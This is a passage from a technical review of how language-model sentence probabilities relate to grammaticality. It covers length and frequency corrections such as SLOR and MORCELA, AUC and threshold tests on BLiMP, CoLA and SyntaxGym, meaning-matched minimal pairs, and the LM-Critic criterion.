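
The argument assumes that the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences express similar messages, and Hu and colleagues don't guarantee that it holds for other collections. If someone picked grammatical sentences with common words and ungrammatical sentences with rare words, subtracting word frequency would raise the scores of the ungrammatical sentences.

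Even a good correction removes only the part of a message's rarity that length and individual word frequencies can predict. "The cats drove Alice to work" is short and made of fairly ordinary words. It is improbable because cats do not drive, so "drove" is surprising after "The cats". Suppose its words are, on average, three times as probable in their positions as they are in text at large. Its SLOR is then the logarithm of 3, or 1.1, well below the 3.4 of the sentence with "them sleep".

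Hu and colleagues show that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information between each word and the words before it. This quantity measures how much more probable a word is after a particular beginning than it is in general. Grammar affects it, since "they" fits better than "them" after "because", but meaning affects it too. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues more generally that surprisal may rise for semantic or pragmatic reasons as well as grammatical ones, and that the resulting values can overlap.

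Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, tested whether log-probability tracks sense more closely than grammar. They wrote or collected 27 grammatical but nonsensical sentences, including Chomsky's, and found 36 sensible strings in the British National Corpus with the same sequences of parts of speech. For two sizes of GPT-2, log-probability had a correlation of about 0.76 with making sense. On a large collection of linguists' examples, its correlation with being grammatical was only 0.15 to 0.18. Correcting for length and word frequency with SLOR lowered the correlation with sense to between 0.52 and 0.55 and raised the correlation with grammar to between 0.25 and 0.27, so the corrected score still followed sense more closely than grammar. The figures for sense are rough because they come from only 63 strings.

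### SLOR and human ratings

Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed SLOR in 2012 for a different task, and Lau and colleagues applied it to acceptability. To get sentences of varying quality, Lau and colleagues machine-translated ordinary sentences into another language and back, which introduced errors. Crowd workers rated the results. The researchers then computed the correlation between the average ratings and the scores of several language models, each trained on about 100 million words. The table gives the results for a recurrent neural network, along with two estimates of how well one person's ratings agree with everyone else's.

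| Source of sentences | Log-probability | Mean log-probability | Bayes factor, unigram | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.67, 0.71 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.74, 0.78 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.77, 0.76 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70, 0.73 |

Correcting for word frequency without dividing by length did not help in three of the four collections. It made the correlation much worse in English and Spanish Wikipedia, as one would expect, because the score grows with every additional word. Making both corrections clearly improved the correlation in all four.

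Lau and colleagues also tried scoring sentences by their least probable words, on the theory that a grammatical error should make one word abnormally improbable. They adjusted each word's log-probability for its frequency and took the lowest value. On English Wikipedia this gave a correlation of 0.51, lower than SLOR's 0.57. Using the third-lowest value instead gave 0.62, the joint best result for that collection. The lowest value probably often comes from an unexpected name or topic rather than an error.

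SLOR's performance varies between studies, and *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that it performed poorly with the models tested there. SLOR also assumes, with little justification beyond simplicity, that word frequency should get exactly the same weight as the model's log-probability and that dividing by length removes the whole effect of length.

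Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced these assumptions with numbers estimated from data. Their score, MORCELA, is

[log p(s) − β Σ log q(w) + γ] / N

where β sets the strength of the frequency correction and γ adjusts the length correction. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. They fitted β and γ separately for each model, using human ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, and tested the fit on sentences that they had held back. The models came from two families, Pythia and OPT, and ranged from 14 million to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

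SLOR overcorrected for both length and frequency. The best β was below 1 for all the Pythia models, and the best γ was always positive, at roughly 8 to 12. A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences most. If γ is 10, a three-token sentence gains 3.3 and a thirty-token sentence gains 0.3. Most of the improvement came from fitting γ. Fitting β alone helped little or not at all, but fitting it along with γ did help the larger models.

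Some researchers had already used a weaker length correction than dividing by the number of tokens, N. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) includes a score that divides log-probability by ((5 + N) / 6)^0.8. When a sentence grows from three tokens to nine, this divisor increases by 56%, while N triples.

Larger Pythia models generally needed a weaker frequency correction (a lower β). Tjuatja and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at predicting rare words from context. The name of a chemical compound is rare in English but may be quite predictable in a chemistry article, so a model that uses the context well needs less correction for word frequency. The team checked this on about 100 million tokens of text and found that the models with the smallest gap between how well they predicted common and rare tokens generally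 had the lowest β.

For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA improved the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.33 over log-probability and up to 0.17 over SLOR. The reported gains imply correlations of about 0.33 for log-probability, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA. Agreement between two randomly chosen halves of the human raters was 0.86. The familiar corrections had therefore made language models look worse than they are, but even after fitting, the models' correlation with human ratings remains well below the agreement among raters. The sentences also came in pairs whose members were equally plausible, which made the test easier than a general threshold test, where plausibility would vary.

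### The best possible cut-off

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, measured how many sentences a threshold on total surprisal classifies correctly, which a correlation with ratings does not directly show. They took surprisals that other researchers had published for a set of test sentences and searched for the cut-off that classified the most sentences correctly. For two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the best cut-off classified 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly. Both figures are better than guessing by a small but statistically significant margin.

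Leivada and colleagues repeated the search with 13 open-weight models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used their own sentences and BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 minimal pairs that a program built from templates. The best accuracies on the two sets were between 55% and 61%. The researchers chose each cut-off using the correct answers, so a cut-off fixed in advance would probably be a little less accurate.

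For the GPT-3 models, the average surprisal per word and the surprisal of the most unexpected word both gave slightly lower accuracy than total surprisal. Dividing by length therefore does not improve accuracy on every set of sentences.

Accuracy can also mislead when one kind of sentence is more common than the other. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications, and about 70% of them are grammatical. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, who created CoLA, fitted a cut-off to the output of an older recurrent network. Niu and Penn report that it classified 65% of sentences correctly in one part of the test and 71% in another. These figures are higher than those for GPT-3, but calling every sentence grammatical would do about as well.

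A common remedy for this is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for the balance between the two groups. Niu and Penn object that it still requires a threshold. The choice of threshold can be hard to defend, especially when there are too few sentences to choose it on some and test it on the rest. The coefficient also ignores how far a sentence lies above or below the threshold, so a few sentences just on the wrong side can change the result a great deal.

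They recommend the point-biserial correlation instead, which is an ordinary correlation between the scores and labels of 1 for grammatical and 0 for ungrammatical. To show the limits of accuracy, they re-examined an experiment on pronouns such as "herself" in which two models each achieved 100% accuracy, measured by comparing average scores within groups of sentences. The point-biserial correlation was 0.73 for one model and 0.25 for the other, whose scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily.

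On CoLA, the older models' highest point-biserial correlation was 0.19, while both sizes of GPT-2 reached about 0.25 with mean log-probability or SLOR. If the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.25 on CoLA corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. Converting every sentence to lower case changes its probability but not its syntax. Doing so reduced GPT-2's correlation by about as much as replacing the largest version with the smallest, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

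Niu and Penn also had a linguist sort the first 2,010 sentences of CoLA into small groups that illustrate the same point of grammar, often with similar words. Within these groups, GPT-2's median correlation for log-probability was 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for the whole collection. Part of this increase comes from the small size of some groups, because two sentences always give a correlation of 1 or −1 unless their scores are equal. In groups of more than four sentences, the median was still 0.41 to 0.45.

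### How well the scores separate sentences

The AUC also does not require choosing a threshold, and it does not depend on how many sentences of each kind a collection contains. Hu and colleagues used it to compare their five scores on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and on Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion. Meta released Llama-3-70B in 2024 and trained it on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens.

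They drew the sentences from five English collections:

| Collection | Size | Character |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 66,993 pairs | Generated from templates, with a mix of plausible and implausible meanings |
| SCaMP | 134,000 pairs | One half plausible, the other half implausible |
| SyntaxGym | 1,018 pairs | Written by hand to avoid implausible sentences |
| *Linguistic Inquiry* | 1,883 pairs | Examples from journal articles |
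| CoLA | 8,551 single sentences | Examples from linguistics publications |

The frequency corrections depend on how common each token was in the models' training text. The researchers had access to neither training set, so they counted tokens in a million documents from a public collection of web pages.

Neither model's AUC exceeded 0.75 with any of the five scores. Mean log-probability and SLOR consistently did better than the other three, so the improvement came mainly from dividing by length. When Hu and colleagues instead compared the two sentences within each pair, the grammatical one scored higher about 80% of the time.

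Wang and colleagues provide figures for six other models, one of them from late 2025. They used mean log-probability, which they found worked better than the total. They excluded models further trained to follow instructions, because that training changes the probabilities in ways unrelated to grammar. The number before the B in each name is the number of parameters in billions, and ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

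| Model | BLiMP, AUC | BLiMP, correct pairs | CoLA, AUC | SyntaxGym, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.61 | 79% | 0.67–0.69 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60–0.61 | 78% | 0.68–0.70 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.58 | 75% | 0.62–0.65 | 0.49–0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.58 | 75% | 0.62–0.65 | 0.49–0.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.61 | 77–78% | 0.67–0.69 | 0.51–0.55 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.61–0.62 | 79–80% | 0.68–0.70 | 0.52–0.56 |

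The results for BLiMP agree well with those of Leivada and colleagues. If the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences follow bell curves of equal width, and half the sentences are grammatical, a best accuracy of 55% to 61% corresponds to an AUC of 0.57 to 0.65.

Model size made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B has eight times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B but did no better on any of the three collections, and the larger Gemma model did no better than the smaller one. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a tenfold drop in the error rate raised the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.72. The strongest models of 2026 might still do somewhat better, but they are difficult to test because companies seldom release the necessary log-probabilities. Leivada and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had stopped returning them for most of its models.

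AUC depended much more on the collection than on the model. It was highest on CoLA, even though CoLA's sentences do not come in pairs, possibly because linguists tend to build their examples from plain words and everyday situations, which keeps the messages similar in probability. BLiMP's templates produce many odd sentences, and its ungrammatical sentences usually contain only one small error. On SyntaxGym, the mean log-probability did barely better than chance. SyntaxGym groups its sentences by experimental condition, and Wang and colleagues had to decide themselves which conditions counted as grammatical, so the SyntaxGym figures may partly reflect their labels.

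BLiMP also makes it possible to compare different kinds of error. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models.

| Kind of error | Example of an ungrammatical sentence | Correct pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronoun does not match its noun | The cats licked itself. | 98–99% | 0.65–0.69 |
| Determiner does not match its noun | Alice likes these cat. | 91–93% | 0.63–0.67 |
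| Verb does not match its subject | The cats sleeps. | 79–88% | 0.60–0.64 |
| Question about a part of the sentence that does not allow one | Who did Alice leave because she met? | 64–72% | 0.55–0.62 |

The AUC for forbidden questions is low partly because the models often scored an ungrammatical sentence above its grammatical partner. This can't explain the low AUC for reflexive pronouns, because all six models gave the correct sentence the higher score in at least 98 of every 100 pairs. Yet when Wang and colleagues mixed the same sentences together, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 69 times in 100. In the bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.69 means that the standard deviation of correct sentences' scores is about 1.4 times the penalty for an error.

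## Comparing sentences that share an intended meaning

### What cancels and what remains

Taking logarithms of the approximations that Hu and colleagues derive for P(g) and P(u), and subtracting the second from the first, gives

log P(g) − log P(u) ≈ log P(m_g) − log P(m_u) + log(K/ε)

If both sentences are attempts at the same message, the two message terms cancel and only the term for the error, log(K/ε), remains. If an error makes a sentence 10,000 times less probable, as in the earlier examples, the difference is 9.2 in natural logarithms, whether the sentence is about the weather or ancient crustaceans. A second error of the same kind would double the difference.

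The cancellation is only approximate, because people can produce u while trying to say other things. If P(M₁) is again the total probability of all messages whose correct wording is one error away from u, and m is the message of g, then

log P(g) − log P(u) ≈ log(K/ε) − log[P(M₁) / P(m)]

When m is the only likely source of u, the ratio P(M₁)/P(m) is 1 and the last term disappears. Each additional source makes u more probable and narrows the gap.

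### Counting pairs of moons

Hu and colleagues define a meaning-matched pair as a grammatical sentence that expresses a message m and an ungrammatical sentence that is very probably a failed attempt to express m. Given that someone produced the ungrammatical sentence by mistake, the probability that they meant m must be greater than 1 − η, for some small η. A minimal pair is a meaning-matched pair in which the ungrammatical sentence has just one error.

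The eight strings about the moon form 15 meaning-matched pairs, each combining one of the three grammatical strings with one of the five ungrammatical ones. Seven of these are minimal pairs, in which the two strings differ by a single word. The pair "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" is not minimal because all three words differ.

The count of 15 includes pairs that the definition excludes. For each ungrammatical string, the probabilities of its possible intended messages add up to 1, so only one of them can be close to 1. Five ungrammatical strings can therefore form at most five meaning-matched pairs. Suppose, as before, that "The moon emerges" has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and "The moons emerge" 10⁻¹³, and that each error divides the probability by 10,000. Suppose also that "A moon emerges" has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The most likely sources are then as follows.

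| Ungrammatical string | Most likely intended sentence | Probability that the writer meant it |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerge | The moon emerges | 99.999% |
| The moons emerges | The moon emerges | 99.999% |
| A moon emerge | A moon emerges | 99% |
| A moons emerges | A moon emerges | 99% |
| A moons emerge | The moons emerge | 91% |

These five pairs are among the seven minimal pairs. The other two compare "The moons emerge" with "The moon emerge" and with "The moons emerges". A strict reading of the definition would exclude both, because the writer of each ungrammatical string almost certainly meant one moon.

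### How BLiMP builds and scores its pairs

Researchers cannot check the intended message of every sentence in a large benchmark, so they control the words instead. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) does this for 67 grammatical contrasts. For each contrast, linguists wrote a template that sets the phrase order of an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one. A program then filled the template 1,000 times from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, labelled with properties such as whether a noun is plural and what kinds of object a verb takes. The two sentences of a pair have the same length, counted in vocabulary items, and differ in at most one item or in word order.

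| Contrast | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Verbs and their objects | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Questions about part of a phrase | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |

A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, so guessing would score about 50%. In the original tests, GPT-2 scored 81.5%, while a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, scored 61.2%. GPT-2 did best on reflexive pronouns (99.6%) and worst on forbidden questions like the one about the bikes (70.6%).

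To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues showed five pairs from each contrast to 20 speakers of American English and asked which sentence was more acceptable. The majority agreed with the labels on 96.4% of the pairs, and a typical individual on 88.6%. The team had built 69 contrasts but dropped two because the majority disagreed with the labels too often.

Warstadt and colleagues accept odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" on the grounds that both sentences in the pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This informal version of the cancellation argument assumes that an error lowers the probability of a strange sentence as much as that of an ordinary one, which may not be true.

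Two sentences that differ by only one word may also have different intended meanings. Somebody who writes "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" probably left out "to" and wasn't trying to write "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark", so the difference in probability between those two sentences depends partly on how often people write about boasting and disturbing. By contrast, "Which is John fixing bikes?" is easy to read as a scrambled attempt at "Which bikes is John fixing?", which contains the same words.

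Agreement errors allow a better control. Futrell uses sentences that begin "The key to the old cabinets" or "The keys to the old cabinets" and continue with "is" or "are". A model that always gave "are" a higher probability than "is" after "cabinets" would get the plural pair right and the singular pair wrong, scoring 50% overall. Futrell also averages over many sentences, which largely evens out any odd probabilities a model gives to particular words.

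*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, scores BLiMP pairs by log-probability per token instead of the probability of the whole sentence. The two rules agree whenever both sentences have the same number of tokens, but a model may split one of the differing words into more tokens than the other. Suppose the acceptable sentence has six tokens and a log-probability of −30, and the unacceptable one has seven tokens and −33. The acceptable sentence is about 20 times as probable, but its average per token is −5.0, compared with −4.7 for the other, so the per-token rule gives the wrong sentence the higher score. The cancellation argument concerns whole sentences and gives no reason to divide by length. In practice the choice seems to matter little on BLiMP, where Warstadt and colleagues found no drastic differences between their rule and the alternatives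 they tried.

### Do the two members of a pair rise and fall together?

If sentence probability depended on grammar alone, every ungrammatical sentence would have about the same probability, close to zero. If it also depends on the message, an ungrammatical sentence with a common message should be more probable than one with a rare message. Across many pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that share an intended message, the log-probabilities of the two sentences should then be correlated.

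The strength of the correlation depends on how much the messages vary in comparison with the errors. Let σ_M be the standard deviation of the messages' log-probabilities and σ_E that of the cost of an error. If the two are unrelated, the correlation between the members is

σ_M / √(σ_M² + σ_E²)

With σ_M at 3 and σ_E at 1, this gives 0.95. If the pairs are badly matched, so that the log-probabilities of the two messages in a pair are correlated at only 0.5, the result halves to about 0.47. Hu and colleagues therefore predicted that the log-probabilities within pairs would be correlated and that the correlation would weaken as the meanings diverged.

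They tested this on 277,387 pairs. The English pairs came from BLiMP, SCaMP and SyntaxGym, and the Mandarin Chinese pairs came from two similar benchmarks, ZhoBLiMP and SLING. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B scored the English sentences, while a Chinese version of GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 adapted to Chinese scored the Chinese ones. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in each pair were strongly positively correlated for all four models.

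To see whether the correlation weakened, Hu and colleagues needed a measure of how far apart two meanings are. They used sentence embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate neural network assigns to sentences. Its training pushes sentences with similar meanings towards similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two sentences, treated as vectors, the cosine distance between them is

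1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by distance into ten groups of equal size and calculated the correlation within each group. The correlation generally fell as the distance grew.

These results rule out the idea that language models give all ungrammatical sentences the same low probability. They are weaker evidence that the probabilities depend on a message in any sense richer than word choice. "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself" share three of their four words, so even a program that only multiplied the frequencies of individual words would give them related scores. Pairs with a larger cosine distance probably also share fewer words, which would weaken the correlation. This is hardly an objection to Hu and colleagues' account, because they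 include the choice of words in the message.

A high correlation doesn't show sensitivity to grammar either. A model insensitive to grammatical errors would give both members of a pair nearly the same probability, so the correlation would be close to 1. The evidence that the models are sensitive to the errors is that they give the grammatical member the higher probability in about 80% of the English pairs.

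### How well embedding distance measures a difference in message

Ideally, Hu and colleagues would have found the grammatical sentence closest to each ungrammatical one and compared its message with that of the ungrammatical sentence's partner. Doing this for more than a quarter of a million strings is impractical, so they embedded the ungrammatical sentences themselves. The distance between embeddings therefore depends on the error as well as the meaning. Scrambled word order, for example, may move the embedding a long way even when every reader can tell what the writer meant.

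A larger difficulty is that the cancellation requires the two messages to be equally probable, while the embedding measures how similar they are. "The old snails died" and "The ancient crustaceans expired" describe similar events and should have fairly similar embeddings, but one is much more likely to occur in text. Conversely, two sentences about unrelated subjects may have equally probable messages. Hu and colleagues assume only that larger differences in message tend to come with larger differences in probability, which is reasonable on average over thousands of pairs but unreliable for any one pair.

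Embeddings also tend not to reflect differences in wording. A network trained to recognise similar meanings should give almost identical embeddings to "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", although Hu and colleagues class them as different messages. Cosine distance is therefore a rough guide to which pairs are badly matched, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that a particular pair is well matched.

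### Differences in probability and differences in ratings

Hu and colleagues also predicted how the gap within a pair should relate to human judgments. They assume that people's ratings of a sentence depend on how plausible its message is and how well its wording conveys the message. Write a and b for the weights of these two factors, and C for the cost of the error in log-probability. Then

rating of g ≈ a log P(m)

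rating of u ≈ a log P(m) − bC

The message term cancels again, so the ratings differ by bC and the log-probabilities differ by C. These two differences should therefore rise and fall together. If the sentences have different messages, a message term remains in both differences and should weaken the correlation between them.

For minimal pairs, this prediction requires that different errors lower a sentence's probability by different amounts. If every error lowered it by the same amount, C would be identical in every pair and there would be nothing to correlate. The prediction is therefore that the errors people judge worst are also the ones to which a language model assigns the lowest probability. Common slips like "The key to the cabinets are on the table" should only slightly lower both people's ratings and the model's probability.

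The test used existing ratings, in which participants had scored individual sentences from 1 to 7. The English pairs came from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the 213 Chinese pairs came from a syntax textbook. Hu and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to correct for habits such as never using the top of the scale, averaged them for each sentence, and subtracted one average from the other within each pair. They excluded the quarter of pairs with the greatest edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sentence into the other.

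Differences in log-probability correlated with differences in ratings in both languages. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Dutch by other researchers that reported similar results. In English, the correlation weakened as cosine distance increased, as Hu and colleagues had predicted, but in Chinese there was no clear trend.

They suggest several explanations for the Chinese result. The English data included more pairs with large distances, where the correlation fell most. Chinese speakers' judgments might reflect somewhat different factors, or the Chinese embedding network might capture meaning less well. The Chinese data are also too limited to count against the prediction, and the sample size alone could explain the result. Dividing 213 pairs into ten groups leaves at most about 20 in each, and a correlation calculated from so few pairs can easily be wrong by 0.2 or 0.3. Many of the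 pairs also share sentences, because Hu and colleagues made them by combining every grammatical sentence in a textbook example with every ungrammatical one.

### Pairs that share a construction but no message

Linguists often pair examples that illustrate the same construction without trying to match their meanings. In the pair from *Linguistic Inquiry* about the apples and the submarine, for example, both sentences contain a verb followed by a noun built from it, which English allows with "fall" but apparently not with "emerge". Someone who wrote "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" probably meant "The submarine emerged abruptly", so that would be a much better sentence to compare it with than the one about apples.

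The limit on edit distance removes pairs like this one, but edit distance is a crude test of shared meaning. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, so they would pass, though their intended meanings probably differ. Moving a long phrase within a sentence can require many edits yet leave the intended meaning clear.

Some ungrammatical sentences have no grammatical counterpart with the same meaning and nearly the same wording. "Who did Alice leave because she met?" asks which person Alice met whose meeting with her made her leave. The closest grammatical equivalent is something like "Who did Alice meet that made her leave?", which uses different words in a different order. A researcher must either accept the different wording or choose a similar-looking question that means something else.

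### Sentences with two possible messages

The writer of "He went to the store herself" could have meant "She went to the store herself" or "He went to the store himself". If these are about equally likely, neither message has a probability close to 1, so strictly the sentence has no meaning-matched partner.

In this case the violation does little harm. If the two correct sentences are equally probable, the faulty one can arise from either, which doubles its probability. Each correct sentence is then 5,000 times as probable as the faulty one, instead of 10,000 times. The violation causes problems when the correct sentence chosen for the comparison is much rarer than the other one that could have produced the error. The table shows how many times as probable the chosen sentence is as the faulty one, for an error that divides the probability by 10,000 and for a common slip that divides it by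 10.

| All nearby messages, relative to the partner's message | Rare error | Common slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no other source) | 10,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Values below 1 mean that the ungrammatical sentence is more probable, so even a perfectly informed model would rank the pair the wrong way round. This happens most easily with common slips, because a rival message only has to be about ten times as common as the grammatical partner's message to reverse the ranking. One safeguard is to compare an ungrammatical sentence with each of its plausible corrections. If the errors involved are about equally likely, the most common correction should be more probable than the ungrammatical sentence, unless a great many other messages contribute to that sentence's probability.

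### Paraphrases compete for probability

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences that describe the same event can be unfair, because a meaning's probability is divided among all the ways of wording it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) identified this problem in *Surface Form Competition* for multiple-choice tests in which a language model picks the option with the highest probability. If the correct answer is listed as "computer", some of the probability for that idea goes to "PC", which is not an option, so a wrong option with no common synonyms may score higher. They correct for this by adjusting each option's score for how likely the option already was in that kind of task, which is similar to correcting a sentence's probability for the frequency of its words.

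*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as the total probability of all strings that express the same idea as an answer, minus the probability of the listed string, summed over all the answers. It also shows that competition cannot change the outcome if the probability of everything off the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The leader would then stay ahead even if all of that probability belonged to synonyms of the runner-up. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is too small to close the gap of 0.3.

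Whole sentences can never meet this condition. The two sentences in a pair might have a combined probability of one in a billion, with practically all the rest going to other strings. Researchers therefore have to choose the sentences carefully to keep those other strings from affecting the comparison.

Suppose the sentences people use to say that Sam gave the children presents have a total probability of about 10⁻⁹. "Sam gave the children presents" accounts for 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of this, and "Sam gave presents to the children" accounts for most of the rest. "Presents were what Sam gave the children", which is grammatical but stilted, has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁴. If a grammatical error divides a sentence's probability by 10,000, "Sam give the children presents" has a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which makes it six times as probable as the stilted sentence, even though it is ungrammatical.

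Hu and colleagues avoid this by treating each wording as a separate message. "Sam give the children presents" is then a failed attempt only at "Sam gave the children presents", not at any other sentence on the list. This makes tests much harder to build, because the two sentences must share their vocabulary and construction as well as their meaning, apart from whatever the error changes.

### What happens with less controlled pairs

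In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) thought BLiMP's sentences were too repetitive and often too implausible to test grammar well, and preferred sentences that linguists had written by hand. Their collection, LI-Adger, has 519 sentence types from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook by David Adger, with eight plausible examples of each. They arranged these into 2,391 pairs that they describe as matched in vocabulary, such as "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to win".

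All the models fell further short of human performance than they had on BLiMP. A trigram model scored with SLOR did about as well as BabyBERTa, a small neural model designed to learn from about as much language as a six-year-old has heard. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues concluded that if success on such tests made BabyBERTa a good model of how children learn language, the trigram model would be an equally good model of it.

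They also measured how much scores vary among the eight sentences of each type, which share a structure but contain different words. On a common scale, human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554. The average scores for each sentence type correlated well between neural models, but much less well between models and people.

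Hu and colleagues object that pairs without tight controls may make a model look less competent than it is, because a difference in intended meaning can affect a sentence's probability more than the grammatical error does. Shared vocabulary is not enough to prevent this. One group in LI-Adger contains the ungrammatical "Melissa seems that is happy" and two grammatical sentences, "It seems that Melissa is happy" and "Melissa seems to be happy". All three use much the same words, but the ungrammatical one cannot closely match both of the others.

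The objection is strongest against the finding about variability. Eight sentences with the same structure but different words express different messages, so their probabilities should vary even in a model with perfect grammar. People rating acceptability can largely disregard how rare a message is. The objection is weaker against the low scores on pairs, because it doesn't show how many of the 2,391 pairs are badly matched. Scoring well-matched and badly matched pairs separately would show how much of the shortfall comes from the messages.

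The comparison between BabyBERTa and the trigram model also has problems. The trigram model learned from 100 million words, about 20 times as many as the version of BabyBERTa trained on speech to children, and its best result used a correction for length and word frequency that the neural models did not get. BabyBERTa predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, so its score for a sentence is a substitute for the sentence probability in Hu and colleagues' derivation. Some of the labels are debatable too. LI-Adger labels "Sarah accurately counted the change" ungrammatical, but people rated it almost as high as "Sarah counted the change accurately" (1.21 and 1.23 on the common scale).

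Vázquez Martínez and colleagues make the opposite criticism of BLiMP, which better matching would not answer. They wrote simple rules based only on the surface features of a sentence, and these rules chose the acceptable sentence in 84% of BLiMP's pairs. One rule for reflexive pronouns accepts a sentence if an even number of its words end in "s". It accepts "Many girls insulted themselves" and rejects "Many girls insulted herself", and it is right about 80% of the time on that contrast. For questions like the one about John's bikes, rejecting any sentence whose second word is an auxiliary such as "is" gives 97% accuracy.

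The researchers wrote these rules knowing the answers, and they do not claim that language models use anything similar, but the rules show that a model could in principle score well without representing sentence structure. The results for subject-verb agreement give some idea of how well simple word patterns can work. In four of BLiMP's six agreement contrasts, the verb comes directly after its subject, and a 5-gram model trained on about three billion words of news did only slightly worse than the neural models. In the other two, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, and the 5-gram model fell far below chance. The neural models also did worse there, by up to 20.5 percentage points, but their results show that they had learned a pattern that spans several words. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that "agree with the first noun" would be enough, because the first noun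 in these sentences is always the subject.

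## Judging one sentence against small edits of itself

Building a minimal pair requires already knowing the correct version of the sentence, so a program cannot use this method to decide whether a single sentence found on a web page is grammatical. Yasunaga and colleagues built LM-Critic for this case. It makes many small edits to the sentence, one of which may be the correction, and scores the original and every edited version with a language model. It classifies the original as grammatical only if no edited version is more probable.

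### The criterion and its proof

Yasunaga and colleagues start from two assumptions:

1. If a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one have the same intended meaning, the grammatical one has the higher probability.
2. Every sentence x has exactly one grammatical version, which is x itself if x is grammatical and its correction if not. The local neighbourhood of x, written B(x), consists of this grammatical version and all the ungrammatical versions of it.

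The criterion is then

x is grammatical if and only if x = argmax p(x′), over all x′ in B(x)

where argmax picks out the member of the set with the highest probability.

The proof starts with the case where x is grammatical. By the second assumption, every other member of B(x) is then an ungrammatical version of x, and by the first, each of these is less probable than x. So x has the highest probability in B(x). If x is ungrammatical, B(x) contains its correction, which is more probable by the first assumption, so x does not have the highest probability.

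This argument uses no cut-off. A sentence only has to be more probable than small edits of itself, so a grammatical sentence with a very rare message can pass no matter how low its probability is.

Since the proof is valid, the criterion can give a wrong answer only where an assumption fails. The first assumption is close to what Hu and colleagues later derived for meaning-matched pairs, and it fails when a second, much more common message could have produced the ungrammatical sentence. Yasunaga and colleagues give exceptions to the second assumption. The string "asdfghgfdsa" has no correction, while "The cat sleep" has two, "The cat sleeps" and "The cat slept". Having two corrections doesn't matter when the program is judging "The cat sleep", because either one is enough to reject it. But if "The cat sleeps" is among the edits of "The cat slept" and has a higher probability, the program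 wrongly rejects "The cat slept".

### One sentence, step by step

The program cannot list every faulty version of a sentence, so it draws a random sample of edits. A character edit inserts a lowercase letter, deletes or replaces a character, or swaps two adjacent characters. A word edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, using lists from an earlier error-correction system. The standard sample contains 100 edited versions.

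Suppose the sentence is "My sister play chess". The table shows it with five possible edits. The log-probabilities are invented.

| Version | Edit | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| My sister play chess | None | −29.2 |
| My sister plays chess | Insert a letter | −20.0 |
| My sisters play chess | Insert a letter | −23.0 |
| My sister pay chess | Delete a letter | −35.1 |
| My sister play chses | Swap two letters | −41.6 |
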